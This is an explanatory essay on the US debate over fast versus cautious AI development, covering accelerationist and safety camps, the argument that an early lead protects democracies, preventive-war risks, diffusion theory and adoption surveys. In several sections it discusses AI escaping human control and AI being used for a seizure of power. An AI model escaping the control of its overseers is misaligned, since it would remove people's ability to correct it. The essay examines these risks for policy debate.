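# Fast adoption or cautious deployment of AI: the US debate over strategic advantage, safety and fear of catastrophe

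## What are the two sides arguing about?

Since 2023, Americans have argued over how fast to build artificial intelligence (AI) and how fast to put it to use. One side wants the industry to move as fast as it can, with few legal limits. Its supporters expect AI to make everyone richer and healthier, and they think democracies that move first will gain a lasting advantage over autocracies, especially China. They regard most talk of catastrophe as hysteria. The other side argues for cautious deployment, meaning that companies should release or scale up powerful AI only as fast as they can show that it is safe. Its supporters worry about accidents and misuse, and many also worry that AI could escape human control altogether.

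Mostly specialists had this argument until the AI company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. President Trump refused two days later, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Trump and his allies call the safety worries overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

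### Building, release and adoption

"Speed" can mean the speed of three different activities, and the sides often argue past each other because of it.

Engineers build a model by training it. They run huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips, which adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does useful work. The company releases the model when it decides to let outsiders use it. Usually it keeps the parameters to itself and sells access, which it can cut off. Sometimes it publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called an open-weight model, and after that nobody can withdraw it. A hospital, bank or army adopts the model when it reorganises some of its work around it. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion, and it can lag the invention by decades. Early adoption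 means putting AI to use before rivals do. A country could do that with models somewhat behind the frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, and a country that built the best model in the world could still use it poorly.

A person can want a different speed for each of these. For example, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute open letter that started the public quarrel, called on all labs to stop only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit headed by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would not ban AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market. The letter's signatories hoped for a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy what the labs had already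 made.

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". A reviewer in Fortune (2023) reasonably asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. But Andreessen was writing about AI "that was prevented from existing", and a pause in building models would delay some later uses, including medical ones. The two sides mainly disagree over how much harm that delay would do compared with the danger it would avoid.

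### The quarrel of 2023

The pause letter described labs "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that no one, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It argued that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks are manageable. Labs and independent experts would use a six-month pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The letter called on governments to impose the pause if labs did not stop quickly. It has 31,810 signatures, including Musk's. The Future of Life Institute named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among the letter's early supporters.

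At the end of May 2023 another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter statement, only one sentence long. Its signatories declared that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, along with Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Amodei signed too, as did executives of Microsoft and Google but not of Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing it on the forum LessWrong. The statement contains no policy, so signatories could keep training larger models, which is roughly what the heads of the leading labs did.

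Andreessen answered a week later. He had helped create Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in many AI start-ups. In an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World", he dismissed the prevailing fears about AI as a "moral panic", as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023). He considered the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take people's jobs, widen inequality and help people do bad things. He accepted only the last, and thought AI itself would provide much of the defence against it. He argued that companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they like, but that the law should stop the biggest of them from writing rules that only they can meet. The essay ended with China and the slogan "We win, they lose", and called for the West to drive its AI to "absolute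 global dominance".

Andreessen argued that the fear of extinction rests on a "category error". AI is "math — code — computers", in the words that Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, quotes from the essay, and so it has no wish to kill anyone. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who fear extinction mostly do not expect AI to come alive or hate anybody. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their worry as a system far more capable than people that pursues goals incompatible with human interests, at which point nobody could regain control of it. A program can pursue a goal without being alive, as a chess engine does. Andreessen would need to show either that engineers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, or that no system so powerful is coming.

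By then Andreessen had allies in a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which took shape online in 2022 in a newsletter by four pseudonymous writers. One of them, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism, whose members try to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and many of whom rank AI among the gravest dangers. Verdon and his followers want human-level AI as soon as possible, partly because of an unusual argument from thermodynamics. They say that life exists to use up the universe's energy, so civilisation should use ever more of it. They consider the risk of extinction negligible, and say that even if it were not, many AIs competing in a market would contain it better than a government could. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator,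 both put "e/acc" in their social media profiles.

In the ordinary sense, an "accelerationist" is anyone who wants society to build and adopt AI as fast as possible with few legal limits. Many such people have no interest in thermodynamics. Andreessen's manifesto has a similar definition, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project: "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

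Members of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers". "Doomer" is a hostile label for someone who thinks AI may kill or disempower humanity, and it lumps together people who agree on little else. eNCA's guide to the camps, *Doomers and boosters* (September 2026), applies the label to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. The guide also counts Amodei as a doomer, though his company builds frontier models. Amodei himself dislikes "doomerism", which he thinks peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

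### Three disputed claims

The main argument for speed is that democracies that adopt AI early will gain a strategic advantage over autocracies. In the strongest version, this is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. In a milder version, it is only a richer economy and a better-equipped army than China's. Speakers often switch between the two, but evidence for the milder version is not evidence for the stronger one. *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, published by the Belfer Center, describes a debate between Harvard students about the case for speed. One team argued that "the most dangerous risk is strategic technological inferiority", so an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The other team replied that speed and innovation don't produce security without the supply chains, rules and legal authority to turn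 them into something usable.

Advocates of caution answer that racing itself makes AI less safe, because fear of losing gives companies a reason to cut testing short and governments a reason to let them. An early lead might bring a real advantage while the race for it makes disaster more likely, and the choice would then be between the danger of falling behind and the danger of disaster. Senator Ted Cruz made that choice on his podcast, saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese." Hausenloy, who reports the remark, objects that beating China does no good if the United States loses control of its own AI systems in the process.

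Another claim is that talk of doom will die down as people get used to the technology. Calling the fear a moral panic more or less implies this, since panics pass. But fear can fade either because the danger was never real or because people have stopped paying attention to it. Amodei thinks inattention explains much of the change. According to SiliconANGLE's account of his view, the conversation swung towards opportunity after the doomerism of 2023 and 2024 and began to ignore real threats, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A survey showing calmer users would therefore support the prediction about opinion, but it would not show whether the technology is safe.

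### Who stands where

People disagree mainly about whether superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is near and whether its builders could control it. Some experts expect whoever builds it first to dominate the world, while others expect humanity to lose control. Amadori and colleagues, who collected experts' public statements, found that these two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether it can be controlled. A third group expects AI to take over much human work without upending the economic or military order.

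People want speed for opposite reasons, depending on how soon they expect human-level AI. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes "sprinters", who think it is close and will give permanent advantages to whichever country gets it first. They would put everything into training the best model, even if that meant scrapping a new fighter or submarine programme. Webster warns that if they are wrong about the timing, hundreds of billions of dollars will have been lost and China may have cemented its industrial lead. "Marathoners" doubt that human-level AI will arrive by 2030, if ever. They want fast adoption, industry by industry, and care less about who has the best model. Webster sided with them in August 2025 because human-level AI looked unlikely in the near term. That judgement now looks dated. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*,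 observes that AI models could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at major AI companies.

The cautious camp is also divided. Some want a global halt. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence", which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Others, including Amodei, want to slow, but not stop, progress on the most capable models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei also wants the United States to be ahead, and has written that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". A global halt would need China's agreement or some means of enforcement. To slow down and still be ahead, the United States would need a lead large enough to give some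 of it up.

The table shows the main positions as of December 2026. The names come mostly from eNCA, Garekar, Webster and Hausenloy. Webster and Hausenloy wrote in 2025, and some of the people they list may have changed position since.

| Position | What they expect | What they want | People and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Great benefits; fears of catastrophe overblown | Fast building and adoption, little regulation | President Trump, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks (formerly the White House AI czar), Garry Tan, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia |
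| Sprinters for national security | Human-level AI soon, with lasting power for the first to hold it | Build it before China does and restrict China's chips | Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser |
| Marathoners | Uneven change, one industry at a time | Wide adoption at controlled cost | Elsa Kania, Kyle Chan, Jordan Schneider |
| Sceptics | Human-level AI decades away, if it comes | Spending only where the benefit is plain | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Gary Marcus |
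| Pacing the frontier | Very powerful AI soon, safety work behind | A coordinated slower pace | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Google's AI leadership |
| Prohibition | Loss of control | No superintelligence until science and the public agree | Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute |
| Populist Right | Lost jobs, "machine gods", a new cold war | Protection for workers, no escalation with China | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |

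Several people and companies are hard to place on either side. Webster counts Amodei, Altman and Musk as sprinters, while Hausenloy treats Amodei as an ally of the China hawks because he supports export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips abroad. eNCA's guide puts OpenAI in a cautious middle group with Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as a company that talks about the dangers while still accelerating. The guide lists Yann LeCun as an accelerationist mainly because he has spent years dismissing the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the Turing Award. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), the technology writer Venkatesh Rao makes an accelerationist's argument for slowing down, on the principle that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

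Each camp also accuses the other of greed. Accelerationists say that safety rules would let the big labs crush smaller rivals, and critics call Amodei a hypocrite for selling the technology he warns about. Andreessen invests in AI companies and sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes, and Huang sells AI chips. These interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't show whether anyone can control a superintelligence. Webster likewise doesn't dismiss the sprinters' claims because of their obvious conflicts of interest. He points out that recent advances in AI have consistently outpaced experts' forecasts.

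## Why might an early lead in AI protect democracies?

Some supporters of speed want a democracy to gain a decisive strategic advantage before an autocracy can. Their full argument has five premises:

1. Very powerful AI is near, probably within a few years.
2. A lead in AI compounds, so whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead.
3. The leader can convert its lead into economic and military dominance.
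4. A democracy would hold this power and would use it better than an autocracy.
5. The leader would keep control of the AI.

If all five are true, democracies should get ahead and stay there. (The argument also assumes that China is after the same thing, which several critics dispute.)

The argument depends most on the claims that a lead would become dominance and that the leader would keep control of its AI. If powerful AI takes twenty years to arrive, the argument will still apply then, and if a lead doesn't grow by itself, governments can try to protect it in other ways. But a lead without dominance only makes a country richer and better armed, and a country that loses control of its AI gains nothing from leading. Supporters argue at length that a lead would bring dominance, but they mostly assert that the leader would keep control. They also offer little support for the claim that a democracy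 could safely hold so much power, and Amodei, the claim's best-known advocate, has published many of the doubts himself.

### Three statements of the argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for a coalition of democracies. The coalition would secure its supply chain, build bigger models quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then have "robust military superiority" as a stick and, as a carrot, a share in the benefits of powerful AI for countries that support it. The offer would be rather like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same deal and giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal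 1991", with democracies permanently dominant, as they seemed to be when the Soviet Union collapsed. He called the strategy his "current guess" and said it would be very difficult to carry out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a more drastic case four months earlier in "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* he wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. He expected billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human, to work day and night on new weapons that would make every older army obsolete within a few years. He also feared that superintelligence would give dictators robot police and soldiers that always obey, putting an end to the coups and uprisings that have brought down dictators in the past.

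Amodei's company, Anthropic, updated the argument in May 2026 with *2028*, a policy paper. It describes two scenarios for that year, when the company expects AI that can transform the economy to have arrived. In the good scenario, the United States has cracked down on chip smuggling, on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and on sales of chipmaking equipment. It has also curbed distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and has promoted American AI at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. When American labs make a big advance in 2028, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to secure their computer networks and set international rules. More countries side with the United States, which strengthens it further, and it can press China for cooperation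 on AI and trade.

In the bad scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind US models, and China adopts them faster across its economy and army. Wide use can make up for a slightly weaker model, so the balance of power shifts toward China. Chinese hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap, good-enough AI on older chips for customers in much of the Global South.

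Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. This claim is milder than Aschenbrenner's and needs less evidence. The company also stands to gain from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### Is powerful AI near, and does a lead grow?

The evidence that powerful AI is near is good and getting better. Models have improved predictably with more computing power for over a decade, and Amodei wrote in June 2026 that another year or two of this would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Researchers used to expect a longer wait. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey and notes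 that estimates have fallen fast since then, with many people now expecting human-level AI within a decade. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that Aschenbrenner's forecasts for specific dates look more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

Anthropic says an early lead in AI could compound. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better training methods, which let it get more out of every chip. Its models then begin to help build their successors. In January 2026, AI was already doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the extreme case, called an "intelligence explosion", each generation of AI builds a better one in less time, and a small head start could become an enormous one.

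Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If extra chips and data bring smaller and smaller gains, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. The follower can also train on the leader's outputs or steal the model. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally at level two or three, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft, and thought an hour-long call would be enough to pass on the key training methods.

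Anthropic's own figures cast doubt on the idea that leads compound. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, yet Anthropic puts American models "at least several months ahead". A twenty-five-fold advantage in chip production should give a larger lead. Anthropic blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and it may well be right. If so, the lead will grow only if governments close those routes. Washington has partly done the opposite by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as Rendall and colleagues point out.

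### From a better model to dominance

Aschenbrenner's case that superintelligence would bring dominance rests largely on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30.

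The military value of an AI lead depends on its length. If AI compressed ten years of military progress into one, a six-month lead would be worth five years, and armies with five-year-old equipment don't usually collapse. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive, but only if AI improves explosively during those months. The Gulf War is also an imperfect comparison, because the coalition had already fielded its smart bombs and better tank sights with trained crews, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

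An early lead in AI may not bring dominance, because nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter a stronger one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that the leader would have to be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent, and that its military abilities would have to jump suddenly. If they grew gradually, other states would build their own AI and keep up. Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could find a nuclear power's submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was left. The political scientist James Fearon replies that such schemes could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can settle the matter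 in advance, and compare it to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

It is also unclear how large a lead would have to be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI improving through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a country could dominate any country below it, even one just a level behind.

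In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) puts the same doubt in practical terms by asking what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. He was answering Amodei, who had written that a Chinese lead would let projects linked to the Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Those drones would still require minerals, factories and units trained to fly them. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't just stop developing AI. He says a lead would matter, for example, if China could hack American weapons and infrastructure and American systems couldn't detect the attacks, stop them or recover. He wants people who warn about a Chinese lead to name a gap like that.

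Aschenbrenner's explanation is that robots would do the building and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. Amodei offers no such explanation for his claim about drones. A lead of several years in superintelligence might well be decisive, but nobody has shown that a lead of a few months would be.

### What would the losing side do?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would rationally treat an American project to build it as a threat to their survival. Expecting to lose permanently if they waited, they might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete. They might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean,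 but supporters of a race assume that it would. The project might stay secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, but in that case the United States could still lose.

Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous", at least at first. He proposes a deal in which the United States, once it is clearly going to win, promises not to interfere in China's affairs and offers to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons. He expects China to negotiate because it would know that it couldn't win.

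The timing of the offer is a problem because China would have most reason to attack shortly before it, when it could see defeat coming and could still prevent it. China would also have to trust a promise that the United States could later break at will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially plausible when the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate others. Amodei's plan does a little better because his coalition would offer benefits from the start, though its worst adversaries would still receive them last.

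Preventive war is far from certain. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might fail, and that it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and an AI race would make any crisis there more dangerous.

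Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race. The United States could lose, humanity could lose control of the AI (in which case nobody wins), or the race could lead to war. They think war could happen even if neither side planned it. Governments might hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time. And since nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides could go into a crisis expecting to win.

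Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang have proposed a plan for stability that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The great powers would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence, so that nobody would build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might delay superintelligence for a while. But missiles can't destroy algorithms, and as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually no longer need giant data centres. Good security could also make quiet sabotage impossible and leave only bombing, and a government might bomb after guessing wrongly what its rival was training.

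### Would a democracy use it better?

A democracy would plausibly use powerful AI better than the Chinese government would. Anthropic notes that Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang already use facial recognition and mass surveillance to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Autocrats have always needed people to do their watching and arresting, which has limited them, but powerful AI could remove that limit.

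But it could remove the same limit in a democracy. Amodei warned in June 2026 of a "surprise seizure of power", and said that automated drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he called it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems have the maturity for such power. He wants democracies to use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Even in his optimistic 2024 essay, Amodei saw "no strong reason" to believe that AI inherently favours democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance much better.

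Katzke and Futerman think that winning the race would probably undermine American democracy. The few people in control of a system that could overpower China would also have overwhelming power at home, and a fast, secret project would give the public no say in how they used it. Elections and courts are a good reason to trust a democracy more at the start, but they may not survive once its leaders no longer need soldiers and police to cooperate. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner shows that they would.

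Some critics ask whether AI development in the United States is democratic even now. Lovely (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that "no one voted for this." Amodei says his essays have constantly called for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Others reject the contest between nations. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy goes against US security interests. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for writing about AI's dangers without mentioning the United Nations.

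### Would anyone stay in control?

Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions driving the race make it more dangerous. On those assumptions, an AI that could defeat China's army could also defeat the American one if it escaped. The AI would bring dominance only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when loss of control is most likely.

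Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would delay technical safety work too. But laws and treaties take time however good the models are, and they would still be necessary if engineers solved alignment completely. A small group could use an obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, or a series of smaller shocks could add up to a collapse. People could also hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they could no longer take them back.

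The best reply comes from Aschenbrenner, who argues that a lead would allow the United States to slow down, though he does not claim that controlling AI will be easy. With a two-year lead, the country could "cash in" perhaps six months to get safety right, but with only two months it would race on "no holds barred". Anthropic also thinks a long lead would be safer than a close race.

This is a good reason to prefer a long lead to a short one, but six months might still not be enough, and a government that had raced for years might not choose to stop. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 leaves out the possibility that an American system escapes control.

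The lead also has to be long enough to allow a slowdown. A six-month delay would leave eighteen months of a two-year lead, but it might use up all of the "several months" that Anthropic estimated in May 2026. Amodei called for a slower pace that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he would let companies slow down only as much as the American lead allows.

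## Does advantage come from the best models or the widest use?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a major technology through the whole economy does much more to make a country powerful than inventing it. The bank JPMorganChase thinks the United States is betting that frontier models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting on wide adoption, especially in physical systems such as factories.

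### Ding's theory

Ding writes about general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which are useful in almost every industry. He thinks long-run growth comes from adopting them across many industries, as Wellisz (2024) explains in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book. This takes decades because companies have to redesign their work and train people, so a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding rejects an older theory that great powers rise through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", a phrase the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. On that theory, a country gets ahead by dominating a few new industries and taking the profits before others catch up.

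One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914. On the older theory, Germany should have gained most, because German companies dominated the new chemical industry, above all synthetic dyes. Ding's explanation starts with machine tools, which cut and shape metal. British engineers had led the field early in the nineteenth century. American gun factories then used machine tools to make interchangeable parts. Makers of sewing machines took up the method, followed by makers of bicycles and typewriters and eventually cars. All these industries had to cut metal precisely, so a better tool built for one soon helped the others. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers to install and run the machines, and the engineers agreed on standard screw threads so that parts from different makers fitted together. British manufacturers knew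 about these methods but took them up more slowly. By 1914 an hour's work produced more in the United States than in Britain.

Japan led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding thinks the United States stayed ahead because it trained more software engineers and spread computers more widely.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each has other explanations. The United States of 1900 also had a huge home market and abundant coal and iron. Japan's property and stock bubble burst around 1990, and its working-age population began to shrink a few years later. Ding shows convincingly that dominating a glamorous industry isn't enough, but it is harder to tell how much of the American success came from diffusion.

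### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose country A has the best models, which raise output by 30 percent in the industries that use them. Those industries make up 20 percent of its economy, so total output rises by 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 percent. Country B has weaker models that raise output by 20 percent, but it uses them in half of its economy, so its total output rises by 0.20 × 0.50, or 10 percent.

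Country A could catch up either by spreading its models to a third of its economy or by building models good enough to raise output by 50 percent in the industries already using them. The second is conceivable given how fast models are improving. The calculation also treats quality and spread as separate, although a better model may spread faster because it needs less supervision.

Earlier technologies, such as machine tools, spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and rearrange their work. The main reason to doubt that AI will follow this pattern is that it can do some of the learning and rearranging itself. If it could also do most scientific research, the country with the best AI could invent better versions of everything else, and Ding's theory would not apply to AI.

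Supporters of wide use mostly accept that the best models matter for some purposes. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former Obama adviser David Edelman said that power lies in diffusion, but also that the United States must stay at the frontier "without question". He mentioned critical but narrow uses in national security, and cyberattack is a plausible example. A model that finds a software flaw nobody else can find is valuable even if only one agency uses it. The diffusion theory is therefore a better guide to which country will be richer in 2045 than to whether one country could disarm another in 2030.

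### The American technology stack

Trump's advisers drew on the idea of diffusion to change policy on China. Officials under President Biden had worried that whoever reached AGI first would dominate, so they tried to keep advanced chips from China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in Trump's White House, said that expecting AGI soon had distracted people and done harm, and that events had all but disproved it. If AGI is not imminent, there is less reason to deny a rival chips and more reason to win customers. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is everything a customer needs to use AI, from chips and data centres to models and the software built on them. The 2025 AI Action Plan made exporting the American stack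 a national goal.

Supporters of selling abroad expect foreign companies and governments to build on whatever technology they can buy and to keep the standards that come with it. They expect China to supply these buyers if the United States refuses. Sacks applied this argument even to China, saying it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, thinks the controls slow Chinese labs in the short run but have also pushed China to build a self-sufficient chip industry.

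Ding and Sacks both judge advantage by diffusion, but Ding looks at how widely a country uses a technology at home, while Sacks looks at who sells it to the world. An American company that sells chips to a Chinese car maker earns money and may gain some influence, but the car maker gets the productivity. If Ding is right, chip sales to China help China in the way that matters most. The sales make more sense if Chinese companies could soon make enough good chips themselves, but Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's suggests that they can't yet.

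Nvidia profits from these sales, and Sacks has invested in several AI companies. Transformer has an interest too, since its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which wants tighter controls. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard great anxiety from Europeans about depending on American companies, because Washington might one day cut them off. That fear makes Chinese companies' free open-weight models more attractive. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, more than of any other model family, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

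### Who uses AI more?

The newest estimates of the share of American businesses using AI range from 25 to 56 percent, depending on what counts as use. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks, and 24.6 percent answered yes in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The payments company Ramp counts businesses that paid for an AI product during the month. In September 2026, 55.9 percent of the businesses in its sample did, as Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as "more than half of all businesses", which is an overstatement because Ramp's data cover only its own sample. Ramp's measure can also include companies that pay for AI tools nobody uses and miss those that use free ones.

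The share of businesses that reported using AI to the Census Bureau rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent by late 2025. It then jumped to about 18 percent because the bureau had changed its question, as Tabarrok (2026) explains in *AI and Employment*. The bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The growth since then is real. The rate was between 17 and 20 percent from December to early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and it has kept rising.

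A count of businesses also gives a corner shop as much weight as Walmart. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the October figures by business size and found that 40.7 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms had 32 percent of the workers. An even larger share of individuals, about 41 percent, reported using generative AI, which produces text or images, for work in November 2025, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Some of them presumably use it without telling their employers.

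Chinese figures are harder to find and to trust. China Innovation Watch reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that 47.5 percent of Chinese industrial companies used AI in 2025, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier. It advises caution about a fivefold rise in one year and says the figure can't be compared directly with Western surveys. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found three surveys that covered both countries, whose results conflict.

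| Survey | What counts as use | United States | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | A business used AI in any function in the last two weeks | 24.6% | – | Kent Applied |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A business paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | – | Benaich |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | A person uses generative AI for work | about 41% | – | Allen |
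| IDC, 2025 | An industrial company uses AI or AI agents | – | 47.5% | China Innovation Watch |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | An organisation is "using GenAI" | 65% | 83% | CSIS |
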